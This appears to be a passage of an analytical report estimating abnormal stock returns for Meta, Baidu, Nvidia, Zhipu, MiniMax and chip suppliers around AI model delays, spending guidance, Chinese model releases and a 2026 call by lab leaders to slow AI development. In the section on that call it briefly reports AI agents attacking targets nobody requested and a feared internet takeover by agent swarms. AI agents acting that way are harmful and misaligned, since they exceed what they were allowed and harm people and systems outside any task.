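The Wall Street Journal reported on May 15, 2025, that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier Llama models. Meta first planned to release it in April, then moved the release to June, and then to the fall or later. According to Quartz, staff were debating whether the improvement justified a public release.

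This is a cleaner event than the release of Llama 4, because it happened on a weekday in a calm market. Meta's shares fell 2.35%, while the S&P 500 rose 0.41%:

abnormal return = −2.35% − (1.2 × 0.41%) = −2.8%

That is about $47 billion, which is within the normal daily variation of a share whose returns have a daily standard deviation of 2%. Meta trailed the index again on Friday, bringing the cumulative abnormal return to −4.2%, still short of the 5.5% threshold for statistical significance over two days. The delay may well have cost shareholders something even so.

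By June 2, Meta's shares had risen above their price before the report and had slightly outperformed the index, helped by news that the company planned to let advertisers create whole campaigns with AI.

Meta had never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth (Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). The reaction may have been mild partly because Meta, unlike Apple with Siri, had broken no promise. Meta held the model back because it considered it too weak, and nobody reported a safety concern, so the delay was not restraint in any useful sense.

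### The Scale AI deal and the new labs

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was increasingly frustrated with the company's position in AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta to invest $14 billion in Scale AI*. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake carried no voting rights. Many people saw the deal as a very expensive way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta along with some of his staff.

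On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit that combined the company's AI teams, with Wang as chief AI officer. To staff it, Meta offered some engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Business Recorder's *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026). In August Meta split the unit into four groups. In October it cut about 600 jobs there but kept hiring for the group that built its largest models.

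| Date (2025) | News | Meta | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 13 | First trading day after the Scale AI deal | −1.5% | −1.1% | −0.2% |
| June 30 to July 1 | Meta announces Superintelligence Labs | −2.0% | +0.4% | −2.4% |
| Aug. 19 | Meta splits the labs into four groups | −2.1% | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| Oct. 22 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in the labs | 0.0% | −0.5% | +0.7% |

None of these moves stands out from noise. Investors had known about the Scale deal for days before Meta confirmed it, but starting the window a week earlier gives an abnormal return of only −1.7%. The price was also too small for the deal's effect to show up clearly. Meta was worth about $1.75 trillion, so losing the whole investment would have cost it 0.8% of its market value.

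Investors did not reward Meta for announcing that it would catch up, but they did not clearly punish it either. Its shares made their one big gain of the summer on July 31, rising 11.3% after Meta reported quarterly revenue about 6% above forecasts, mainly because of advertising. Meta still had no leading model, and it had just warned that its spending would grow a lot again in 2026.

### October 30, 2025

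Three months later, Meta published its next results and its shares fell 11.3%, from $751.67 to $666.47. It was their worst day since October 2022, according to Newser's *Meta Stock Plunges After Tax Hit Hammers Earnings* (2025). The S&P 500 fell 1.0%, so Meta's abnormal return was −10.1%, or about $190 billion, which is five standard deviations for a share with daily noise of 2%.

Meta had raised its 2025 capital spending forecast to $70–72 billion, from a range that started at $66 billion, and said the 2026 figure would be "notably larger", according to Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025). Zuckerberg told analysts he wanted to make sure "we're not underinvesting", Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported.

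Meta also took a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion because of a new US tax law, which makes the stock's reaction harder to interpret. The charge cut earnings to $1.05 a share, when analysts had expected $6.72. Without it, earnings would have been $7.25 a share, according to Moneybox's *What to know about Meta's stock drop*.

The tax charge can explain very little of the fall. It was a non-cash accounting entry, and Meta expected the same law to reduce its future tax payments. Even if investors had treated the whole charge as lost money, that would explain a fall of only 0.8% in Meta's market value, less than a tenth of the abnormal loss. Some traders may have reacted only to the headline number, but that part of the fall should have reversed within days, and the shares kept falling into November.

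Spending is the better explanation, although the midpoint of the 2025 spending range had moved by only $2 billion. Investors must have been thinking about several years of larger budgets, because the $190 billion loss is as large as if Meta had spent at the 2025 rate for more than two and a half years and earned nothing from it.

Alphabet raised its spending plans the same evening, and its shares rose 2.5% on October 30. Google rents out computing power, so customers were already paying for much of what it built. Meta had no such business, and its models were behind. Its shares seem to have fallen partly because of the spending itself and partly because its perceived lag in AI gave investors one reason to doubt that the spending would earn a return.

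### January and April 2026

Investors' reaction to Meta's results of January 28, 2026 suggests that they did not simply dislike high spending. Meta said it would make capital investments of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Analysts had expected $110.6 billion, according to Molla, a reporter at Sherwood News. Zuckerberg promised a "major AI acceleration", and Goldman (2026) noted that Meta had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

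The shares had risen 8 to 10% by Thursday morning, according to Particle.news' *Meta Jumps After Earnings Beat and $115–$135 Billion AI Budget for 2026*. That brought them to within about 4% of their price before the October fall, while the S&P 500 had risen about 1% since then. Meta had forecast sales for the next quarter about 7% above what analysts expected, and said operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite its AI spending.

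In April Meta raised its spending forecast again, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. This time the shares fell 8.55% to $611.91, erasing about $145 billion in market value, according to Doolpa's *Meta Q1 2026* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026) called it the largest fall in six months and attributed it to fears that the money spent on catching up would not pay off.

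Meta's April results also showed that fewer people were using its apps than in the previous quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares drop after-hours as capex guidance overshadows earnings beat* (2026). This matters a great deal to Meta because it sells advertising. The bank JPMorgan also downgraded the shares, according to *Meta stock slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results* (2026). Both could also have lowered the share price, so the 8.55% fall is an upper estimate of the spending plan's effect, unless good news in the results, such as 33% revenue growth, offset part of that effect.

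A one-time tax benefit of $8 billion also distorted these results, this time upward, lifting earnings to $10.44 a share, against $6.65 expected. The shares fell in April despite this benefit, as they had in October when a tax item reduced profits, so investors evidently looked past both items.

The table compares five sets of results. The third column shows how far the midpoint of Meta's sales forecast for the next quarter was from analysts' expectations.

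| Results | Capital spending plan | Sales forecast | Shares afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30, 2025 | $66–72 billion for 2025, from $64–72 billion | +6% | +11.3% |
| Oct. 29, 2025 | $70–72 billion for 2025, "notably larger" in 2026 | about 0% | −11.3% |
| Jan. 28, 2026 | $115–135 billion for 2026 | +7% | +8 to 10% |
| Apr. 29, 2026 | $125–145 billion for 2026 | about 0% | −8.6% |
| Oct. 21, 2026 | $135–145 billion for 2026, from $130–145 billion | +1% | about +5% |

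Meta raised its spending plans all five times, and its shares rose three times and fell twice. They fell when the sales forecast only matched analysts' expectations. Meta attributed the April increase mainly to higher component prices, according to KIRO 7. That probably made the fall worse, because paying more for the same chips doesn't bring in extra revenue.

The pattern rests on only five results, each containing dozens of numbers, and S&P Global (2026) also put April's sales forecast somewhat ahead of expectations. But the pattern makes sense because Meta uses AI to choose which ads and posts people see, and S&P Global reported that managers credited AI with better targeting and more engagement. A high sales forecast is evidence that the data centers are already bringing in some revenue, regardless of how the chatbot does.

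### The new group's models

The labs' first model, codenamed Avocado, was also late. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had postponed it from the middle of that month to May at the earliest. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, it did worse than the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini from Google, as Apple had recently done.

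Meta's shares were down 4.5% during trading on March 13, after the report, according to Lapshin (2026). Before subtracting the market's own movement, that drop is just over the usual 4% threshold, and a market decline of half a percent would account for the excess. The news was worse for investors than the Behemoth delay because Meta had by then spent nine months and billions of dollars on a new team whose model still could not match Gemini 3.

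On April 8 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new labs. Unlike Llama, it was not open, which upset developers who had built on Meta's earlier models. In Meta's own tests, it narrowly led on a set of health questions and on research using a web browser, according to *Life After Llama*. The shares "extended gains" to almost 7%, according to *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Virginia Business, so they were already rising before the announcement and Muse Spark can explain only part of the gain.

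Fortune reported that an update in July still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard. Meta's shares rose on August 10 after the company said it would make a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, free to download, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026).

Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described the model as leading on personal and professional tasks that a model carries out on its own. Meta's shares rose about 4% that afternoon, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. In the results announcement (Meta, 2026), Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which implies that Meta took 18 months after Llama 4 to reach the frontier.

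Meta's shares fell after both reported delays and rose after all three announcements about Muse models. If the direction were random, all five moves would match the news about 3% of the time (1 in 2⁵). That figure overstates the evidence, because reporters are more likely to mention a share price when it moves the way the story suggests, and because the release of Llama 4 doesn't fit the pattern. Still, investors probably cared about the quality of Meta's models and rewarded finished models more than promises to build them.

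Nine days after Muse Wonder came out, Meta reported revenue growth of 26%, and its shares rose more than 5% in late trading. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed this to sales and the popularity of Meta's new AI tools. The shares rose even though a legal settlement over harm to teenagers had cost Meta almost $10 billion and a judge in New Mexico had just ordered it to pay another $25 billion over an old privacy scandal. Meta's capital spending also exceeded the cash its business brought in. The same would be true of Alphabet, which suffered its record loss the following week.

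Meta spent $35 billion in the quarter, less than the $41 billion investors had expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The lower figure could have pleased people who thought Meta was overspending, but the company had mostly postponed the spending. It had spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September, so its forecast for the year implied $50 billion to $60 billion in the last quarter alone. The shares were still up 5% the day after the results, according to Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026).

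### Lag or spending

Meta's stock fell most sharply after news of its spending plans, losing 11.3% and 8.6% on those two days, compared with 2.4% after the report on Behemoth and up to 4.5% after the one on Avocado. Investors had good reason to stay fairly calm about late models, because advertisers buy space on Facebook and Instagram, and few of them care how Llama ranks on a leaderboard. Meta's revenue grew by more than 20% a year even in the quarters when its models were weakest.

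Investors were already punishing Meta for its spending plans before its problems with Llama. In October 2022 its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a day, after it forecast heavy spending on data centers and virtual reality while its revenue was shrinking. Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes, kept spending on AI.

Only part of Meta's spending can be counted as a cost of being behind, because its budget was expected to grow about as fast as those of other companies, including some with much better models. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expected capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. Analysts expected Meta to spend about $140 billion, 94% more than the year before. The Scale AI stake and the enormous pay packages are easier to attribute to Llama 4, and investors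 hardly reacted to them.

Single-day reactions also miss most of what happened to shareholders. Between May 14, 2025, the day before the Behemoth report, and April 30, 2026, Meta's shares fell 7%, while the S&P 500 gained well over 10%. Two large gains and two large losses on the four results days in that period almost canceled out, so Meta fell behind the index mostly on other days. Investors may have gradually lowered their valuation of Meta because of weak models, budgets they expected to keep growing, or the lawsuits. But with 2% daily noise, the gap between Meta and the index would have to exceed roughly 60% over that many trading days to be distinguishable from chance, so the prices cannot show whether any of these explanations is right.

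## Baidu's Ernie Bot, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Advertising kept Meta's revenue growing while its models lagged, so its share price is a poor guide to how falling behind affects a company that depends on selling models. Two such companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Six months later, Zhipu lost more than 40% of its market value in two trading days after a rival released a better model. Investors had reacted very differently to earlier Chinese releases. Baidu's shares fell when it launched Ernie Bot but recovered in a day, and DeepSeek's R1 model hurt chipmakers' shares far more than those of other developers.

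### Ernie Bot

Baidu, China's leading search company, presented Ernie Bot, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT, on March 16, 2023, five weeks after the Bard demonstration. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, showed prerecorded videos of it doing calculations and speaking Chinese dialects. Only people with an invitation code could try it. Li admitted it was not perfect and said Baidu was unveiling it "because the market demands it".

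Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% while Li was speaking and closed down 6.4%, a loss of over $3 billion, according to NDTV's *China's Baidu Unveils ChatGPT Rival 'Ernie Bot', Investors Disappointed* (2023). Kai Wang, an analyst at Morningstar, blamed the scripted presentation and the lack of a launch date. Kitco (2023) reported that the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, fell 1.72% that day because of fears about banks. Assuming a beta of 1, Baidu's abnormal return was −4.7%, a loss of just over $2 billion.

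On Friday, brokerages including Citigroup tried the chatbot and gave it preliminary approval, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Soars After ERNIE Gets Thumbs-Up From Analysts After Test-Run* (2023). The shares closed up 13.8% at HK$142.40, according to Liu's *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot* (2023). That was about 6.5% above their price before the launch, so the launch would count as a success in an event study with a two-day window.

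Baidu's shares recovered even faster in New York than in Hong Kong. They closed hours before Li's presentation on Wednesday and rose 3.8% from that close on Thursday, according to Toh (2023), in *Baidu stock rebounds after falling sharply in wake of ChatGPT-style bot demo*. Investors in New York had made up the loss before Hong Kong reopened, although US shares in general also rose that day.

Alphabet's shares took about ten weeks to recover from their fall in February. One likely reason for the difference is that outsiders could test Ernie Bot within a day, while Google kept Bard from the public for another six weeks. But Toh also reported other good news for Baidu. More than 30,000 businesses had signed up within two hours to test the chatbot, and on Friday Baidu won permission to run fully driverless taxis in Beijing.

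Testers told Liu that Ernie Bot was still well behind ChatGPT in conversation. Investors seem to have needed reassurance that the product worked, and cared less whether it was the best. On March 27 Baidu replaced a livestreamed launch with a closed-door meeting, and its shares fell by up to 4.5% that morning, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. Both falls came when Baidu showed less than investors had expected. A developer that withholds a model might therefore see its shares fall less if it lets outsiders confirm that the model is good.

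### DeepSeek R1 and the demand for chips

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares R1's release with that of a later Chinese model. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford estimated that training GPT-4 cost $79 million.

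Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would require ever more chips. If DeepSeek could train and run a leading model on far fewer, developers might cut their orders, and Nvidia would earn less than investors had expected. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company.

The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day. Even assuming a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14%. This understates the abnormal loss, because Nvidia's own fall accounts for 1.1 of the index's 1.5 percentage point decline if Nvidia made up 6.5% of the index.

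The fall came a week after R1's release and a month after DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure, on December 27. Taboga attributes the delay to data on R1's popularity and outside analyses, which circulated just before the fall. DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on the Sunday before. Investors may have been reacting to the attention as much as to any new fact about costs.

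Nvidia's shares were back above their old price by late June 2025. Investors who sold had feared that demand for chips would shrink, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. Cheaper AI encouraged people to use more AI, and reasoning models need more computing for each task.

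### Gains for users of AI, losses for suppliers

Cheap open models should help companies that buy AI. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tested this on 3,474 US companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. She classed 733 of them as exposed to generative AI because someone had mentioned it on their earnings calls in 2023 or 2024. Her abnormal returns also adjust for the tendency of small companies' shares to move together, and for the same tendency among cheaply valued companies.

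From January 21 to 28, 2025, the exposed companies outperformed the others by 1.2 percentage points, a difference worth about $200 billion. They outperformed by a further 2.2 points over the next 20 trading days. Companies that had discussed only older kinds of AI gained nothing. Zhao found no effect in the six trading days before the release, or when she sorted companies by whether they had discussed tariffs. The gains were larger among young companies and those short of funds, which fits with DeepSeek having made AI affordable for them. Among 4,600 Chinese companies, the exposed ones outperformed the rest by about 2.1 points.

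Zhao also examined 217 AI providers and hardware suppliers, whose average cumulative abnormal return was −4.6%. Those that had discussed generative AI lost about three percentage points more than those that had not. But when many companies in one industry fall together on the same news, their noise does not cancel out as it does in MacKinlay's calculation for 20 unrelated companies. These 217 companies therefore provide much less evidence than 217 unrelated companies would.

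The result is also little evidence about AI developers. Only seven of the companies are what Zhao calls providers, and those include Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. The rest make computers and electronics. On January 27, according to Taboga, Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, while Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. On average, the four fell about 1%, less than the S&P 500. Meta's shares rose even though it was giving its models away and DeepSeek had just released a better one for free. Investors may have thought that Meta could now build AI more cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a cheap rival, were not yet listed.

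### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. K3 ranked third on an index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months.

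Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. But K3 used many tokens for each task, so Taboga compares the cost of running the whole set of tests behind the index, which was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $5,631 for Fable 5 and $712 for GLM-5.2. K3 was the slowest of the six models he compared. He concludes that K3 was near the frontier in both capability and price. R1 had suggested that AI might need fewer chips, whereas K3 showed that one more company could sell models near the frontier.

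The table gives Taboga's returns for both releases, with the companies that lost most after K3 at the top. The R1 returns run from the close on January 24 to the close on January 27, 2025, and the K3 returns from the close on July 15 to the close on July 17, 2026. He did not subtract the market's movement.

| Company or index | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
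| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

The US indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but in July 2026 shares in rival Chinese laboratories fell the most in percentage terms. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Both models were aimed at programmers with large, complicated projects. Goldman Sachs attributed the falls to doubts about pricing and how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

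The K3 window starts a day too early for Hong Kong. Moonshot released the model in the early hours of July 17, Beijing time, after Thursday's trading in Hong Kong had ended, according to Huxiu's *智谱AI两个交易日跌超3000亿港元，Kimi K3发布打破估值逻辑* (2026). On Friday Zhipu fell 28.49% to HK$1,107 and MiniMax fell 15.62% to HK$216, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Together with Taboga's figures, these imply that Zhipu had already lost about 9% on Thursday and MiniMax about 2%. The release did not cause Thursday's losses unless word of it had leaked.

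Starting the window on Thursday therefore overstates Zhipu's reaction. Ending it on Friday leaves out part of the reaction, because the stock fell another 19.56% on Monday. That brought its loss since the release to 42%, or about HK$306 billion ($39 billion).

In dollars, the losses were not concentrated in China. If Alphabet was worth around $4 trillion, its 6.5% fall came to $260 billion, more than six times Zhipu's loss. Much of Alphabet's fall probably had nothing to do with K3. A sell-off in chip shares was already under way, companies were reporting their quarterly results, and the war between the United States and Iran had just escalated again. For these reasons, Taboga treats his comparison as descriptive and does not try to isolate K3's effect.

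### Why incumbents keep part of their profits

Taboga argues that large US developers were less exposed to K3 because customers buy a service that includes the model, computers to run it, tools such as coding assistants, and a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. Publishing a model's weights gives rivals only the model. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of the launch and had to pause new subscriptions.

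Customers also find it hard to leave because they have built one company's tools into their work and can't easily transfer their past conversations. In mid-2025, closed models (those whose weights are kept private) handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models easily, although they cost around six times as much as open ones. AI companies also sell several models at different speeds and prices, so a rival that matches one model does not replace the whole range. Finally, they can use customers' conversations and corrections to improve their models. Taboga is less sure how long that advantage will last, because rivals may be able to copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers.

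More recent figures from OpenRouter make this protection look weaker. Closed models from the four leading US laboratories accounted for 62% of its traffic in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Their use still almost tripled, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most, so the loss of share elsewhere may be smaller. But a developer whose value depends on keeping a large market share would have reason to worry.

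Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but none of their share prices fell much when K3 came out. Taboga points to their ability to make money from AI through their other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also had some protection because both had invested in Moonshot.

### Listed laboratories as a measure

Small losses at diversified groups can hide large losses in their AI units. Suppose a rival's release cuts the value of any competing model business by 30%. If that business makes up 5% of a group's value, the group's shares fall by 1.5%, which is usually too little for an event study to detect. Shares in a company that only sells models fall by the full 30%. Share prices at Zhipu and MiniMax therefore give a clearer measure of the effect of being overtaken than those at Alphabet or Alibaba can. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, might also provide a clearer measure.

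However, Zhipu's share price was a very unstable measure. Before July 8, only about 11.74 million of its shares were freely tradable, according to FT Chinese's *From scarcity to execution*. That is less than 3% of the company, so a few buyers and sellers set the price for all of it. On July 8, a lock-up agreement that had barred early investors from selling another 25.68 million shares expired. Zhipu then sold up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to The Standard. Together, these changes could have increased the supply of tradable shares almost fivefold in the days before K3 came out, which may have made the fall worse.

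The shares also moved sharply without any release from a rival. They fell 45% from their high on May 29 to June 12, as investors waited for the lock-up to end, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). They rose 13% when it ended, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). If the standard deviation of daily returns was 8%, a fall would have to exceed about 16% to be statistically significant. Zhipu's fall on July 17 was well above that threshold, while MiniMax's was just below it.

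Estimating how Zhipu's shares would have moved without K3 is also difficult. They had been trading for only about 125 days, near the minimum needed to estimate a market model, and had risen more than thirteenfold from their listing price of HK$116.20. An alpha estimated from that period would be around 2% a day, which would imply that the shares normally doubled every seven weeks. Setting alpha to zero, as in MacKinlay's cruder method, is more sensible.

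Zhipu's high valuation made its shares more sensitive to bad news. Its 2025 revenue was $106 million, according to Fortune (2026), and just before K3's release the company was worth more than 800 times that. Such a valuation assumes years of rapid growth. If investors expect revenue to double every year and then decide that the growth will end six months sooner, their forecast of the company's eventual revenue falls by 29%, about as much as the shares fell on July 17. An established developer with more revenue relative to its price would probably lose a smaller percentage from the same setback.

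Some of the premium in Zhipu's share price also came from scarcity, because investors had few other companies to choose from that only made AI models. K3 made it more likely that Moonshot would soon list as well, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do so. Huxiu considers K3 only the trigger for the fall, and counts this fading scarcity and Zhipu's heavy spending among the deeper causes. On that view, part of the 42% loss reflects the prospect of new shares to buy and has little to do with the quality of Zhipu's models.

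MiniMax recovered from its losses sooner than Zhipu. In mid-August MiniMax traded at HK$293, well above its price of about HK$256 just before K3, according to *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解* (吕, 2026). Zhipu touched HK$1,000, about 35% below its earlier price. It had dropped almost 17% that morning, days after releasing an improved model, GLM-5.3, because investors had hoped for a larger one. Both companies' shares fell sharply again in October when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (IT-Times, 2026). The October falls make it less likely that the July falls were a coincidence, though the size of the July falls is a poor guide to what other developers would lose.

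## Suppliers' shares when leading developers speak of slowing or fall short

Zhipu and MiniMax are unusual among AI developers in being publicly traded. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed when their heads called for slower AI development in September 2026, so investors who wanted to act on the news had to trade shares in the companies that supply, fund or compete with them. On the next trading day, September 14, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, while those of several of its largest customers rose. Moves like these are some evidence of what investors think an industry-wide slowdown would cost suppliers, but much weaker evidence of what one developer would lose by slowing down alone.

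### How a developer's pace affects its suppliers

Much of what developers spend on AI goes to a few kinds of supplier. Nvidia designs the chips, Micron and SK Hynix make the memory those chips need, and companies such as CoreWeave build data centers and rent them out. These suppliers' shares should fall if investors expect developers to spend less.

Suppliers' sales depend more on how fast developers are expanding than on how much computing power they already have. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips buys 70,000 a year, 20,000 as replacements and 50,000 to expand. If it expands half as fast, it buys only 45,000. Its suppliers lose 36% of their sales to it, although its capacity still grows by 25% and it can keep selling its existing models.

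Memory makers can lose even more, because different makers' chips are largely interchangeable and prices drop quickly when demand weakens. Data-center owners often borrow to build, and they have to repay those loans even if their customers stop expanding.

### The calls for a slowdown

The first call to slow down came on Saturday, September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

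His plan was milder than his language. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like the access employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would come later, through coordination among companies in democratic countries and eventually among governments.

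According to *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI replied "I agree with Dario", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". Altman added that by pacing they did not mean stopping. By Monday morning no company had announced a change to its development plans.

This was therefore a call for everyone to show restraint, made before anyone had visibly done so. Anthropic announced a delay only in November, alongside Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

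### September 14, 2026

The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6% on Monday and the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Chipmakers' shares fell much further. The table combines CBS News' figures with those in Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), an Associated Press report, and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP. Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) gives the figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are from late that morning.

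| Company | Relation to AI development | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| ASML | Makes machines for chip factories | −6% |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | −5.3% |
| AMD | Designs AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Develops AI as part of a larger business | −2% |
| Amazon | Buys chips and rents out computing power | −1.6% (morning) |
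| TSMC | Manufactures chips for other companies | −1.2% |
| Meta | Develops AI and buys chips | +1.4% (morning) |
| Microsoft | Buys chips and owns part of OpenAI | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Develops AI and buys chips | almost +2% (morning) |
| Adobe | Sells software that AI might replace | +5.3% |

Alphabet and Meta probably gained more by the end of the day. They dominate the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The technology sector, which includes Nvidia, lost 1.67%.

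Nvidia's fall was small by its own standards, since it had lost 17% in a day after DeepSeek's R1 became popular. With the beta of 2 used for that event, its abnormal return was:

abnormal return = −3.4% − (2 × −0.48%) = −2.4%

If Nvidia made up around 8% of the index, its shares fell about 3 percentage points more than the rest of the index. That is roughly $150 billion for a company worth a little over $5 trillion, but still within the normal daily variation of a single share.

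Some other suppliers lost more, with Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials falling between 7.1% and 9.7%, according to *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA. These falls would stand out even if the shares had daily noise of 3%. However, they come from a list of the day's biggest losers in a single industry, which adds little to the evidence.

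The $150 billion loss could have happened even if investors thought a slowdown was unlikely. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, investors only had to raise its probability by 10 percentage points. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, similarly saw a significant new risk for chipmakers even though he did not expect a large slowdown. Leading developers had only recently started new infrastructure investments, he reasoned, but chipmakers' sales forecasts already assumed very strong expansion.

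### Oil, interest rates and earlier losses

Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. Fighting in the Middle East had pushed the price of Brent crude oil close to $110 a barrel in the morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%.

Oil and interest rates explain little of the difference between chipmakers and other companies, though. Both eased during the day, and the ten-year yield ended only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's level. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Higher interest rates should also have hurt software companies, but Intuit gained 5.5% and Autodesk 7.8%. Investors had sold these shares earlier because they feared competition from AI, so the prospect of slower AI development would plausibly lift them. The rise in software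 shares alongside Nvidia's fall is better evidence that the essay moved share prices than Nvidia's fall alone.

Investors also seem to have taken Amodei's warning about hacking seriously. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose between 12% and 14%. Some investors may therefore have sold chip shares because they feared a serious incident, or strict regulation after one, and not only because developers might choose to slow down.

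The sell-off had started before the weekend, so some of Monday's fall may have been a continuation of it. By Monday morning Nvidia had lost 8.4% in a week, according to Tiarsmith, and about five percentage points of that came before Amodei published his essay. Choe wrote that AI shares had been under pressure for a while because their prices had risen so much.

Meta's shares rose about 6% early on September 9 after it launched an AI agent with paid subscriptions, as Moadel (2026) reported in *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers*. Their smaller gain on Monday could simply have reflected continued enthusiasm about the launch.

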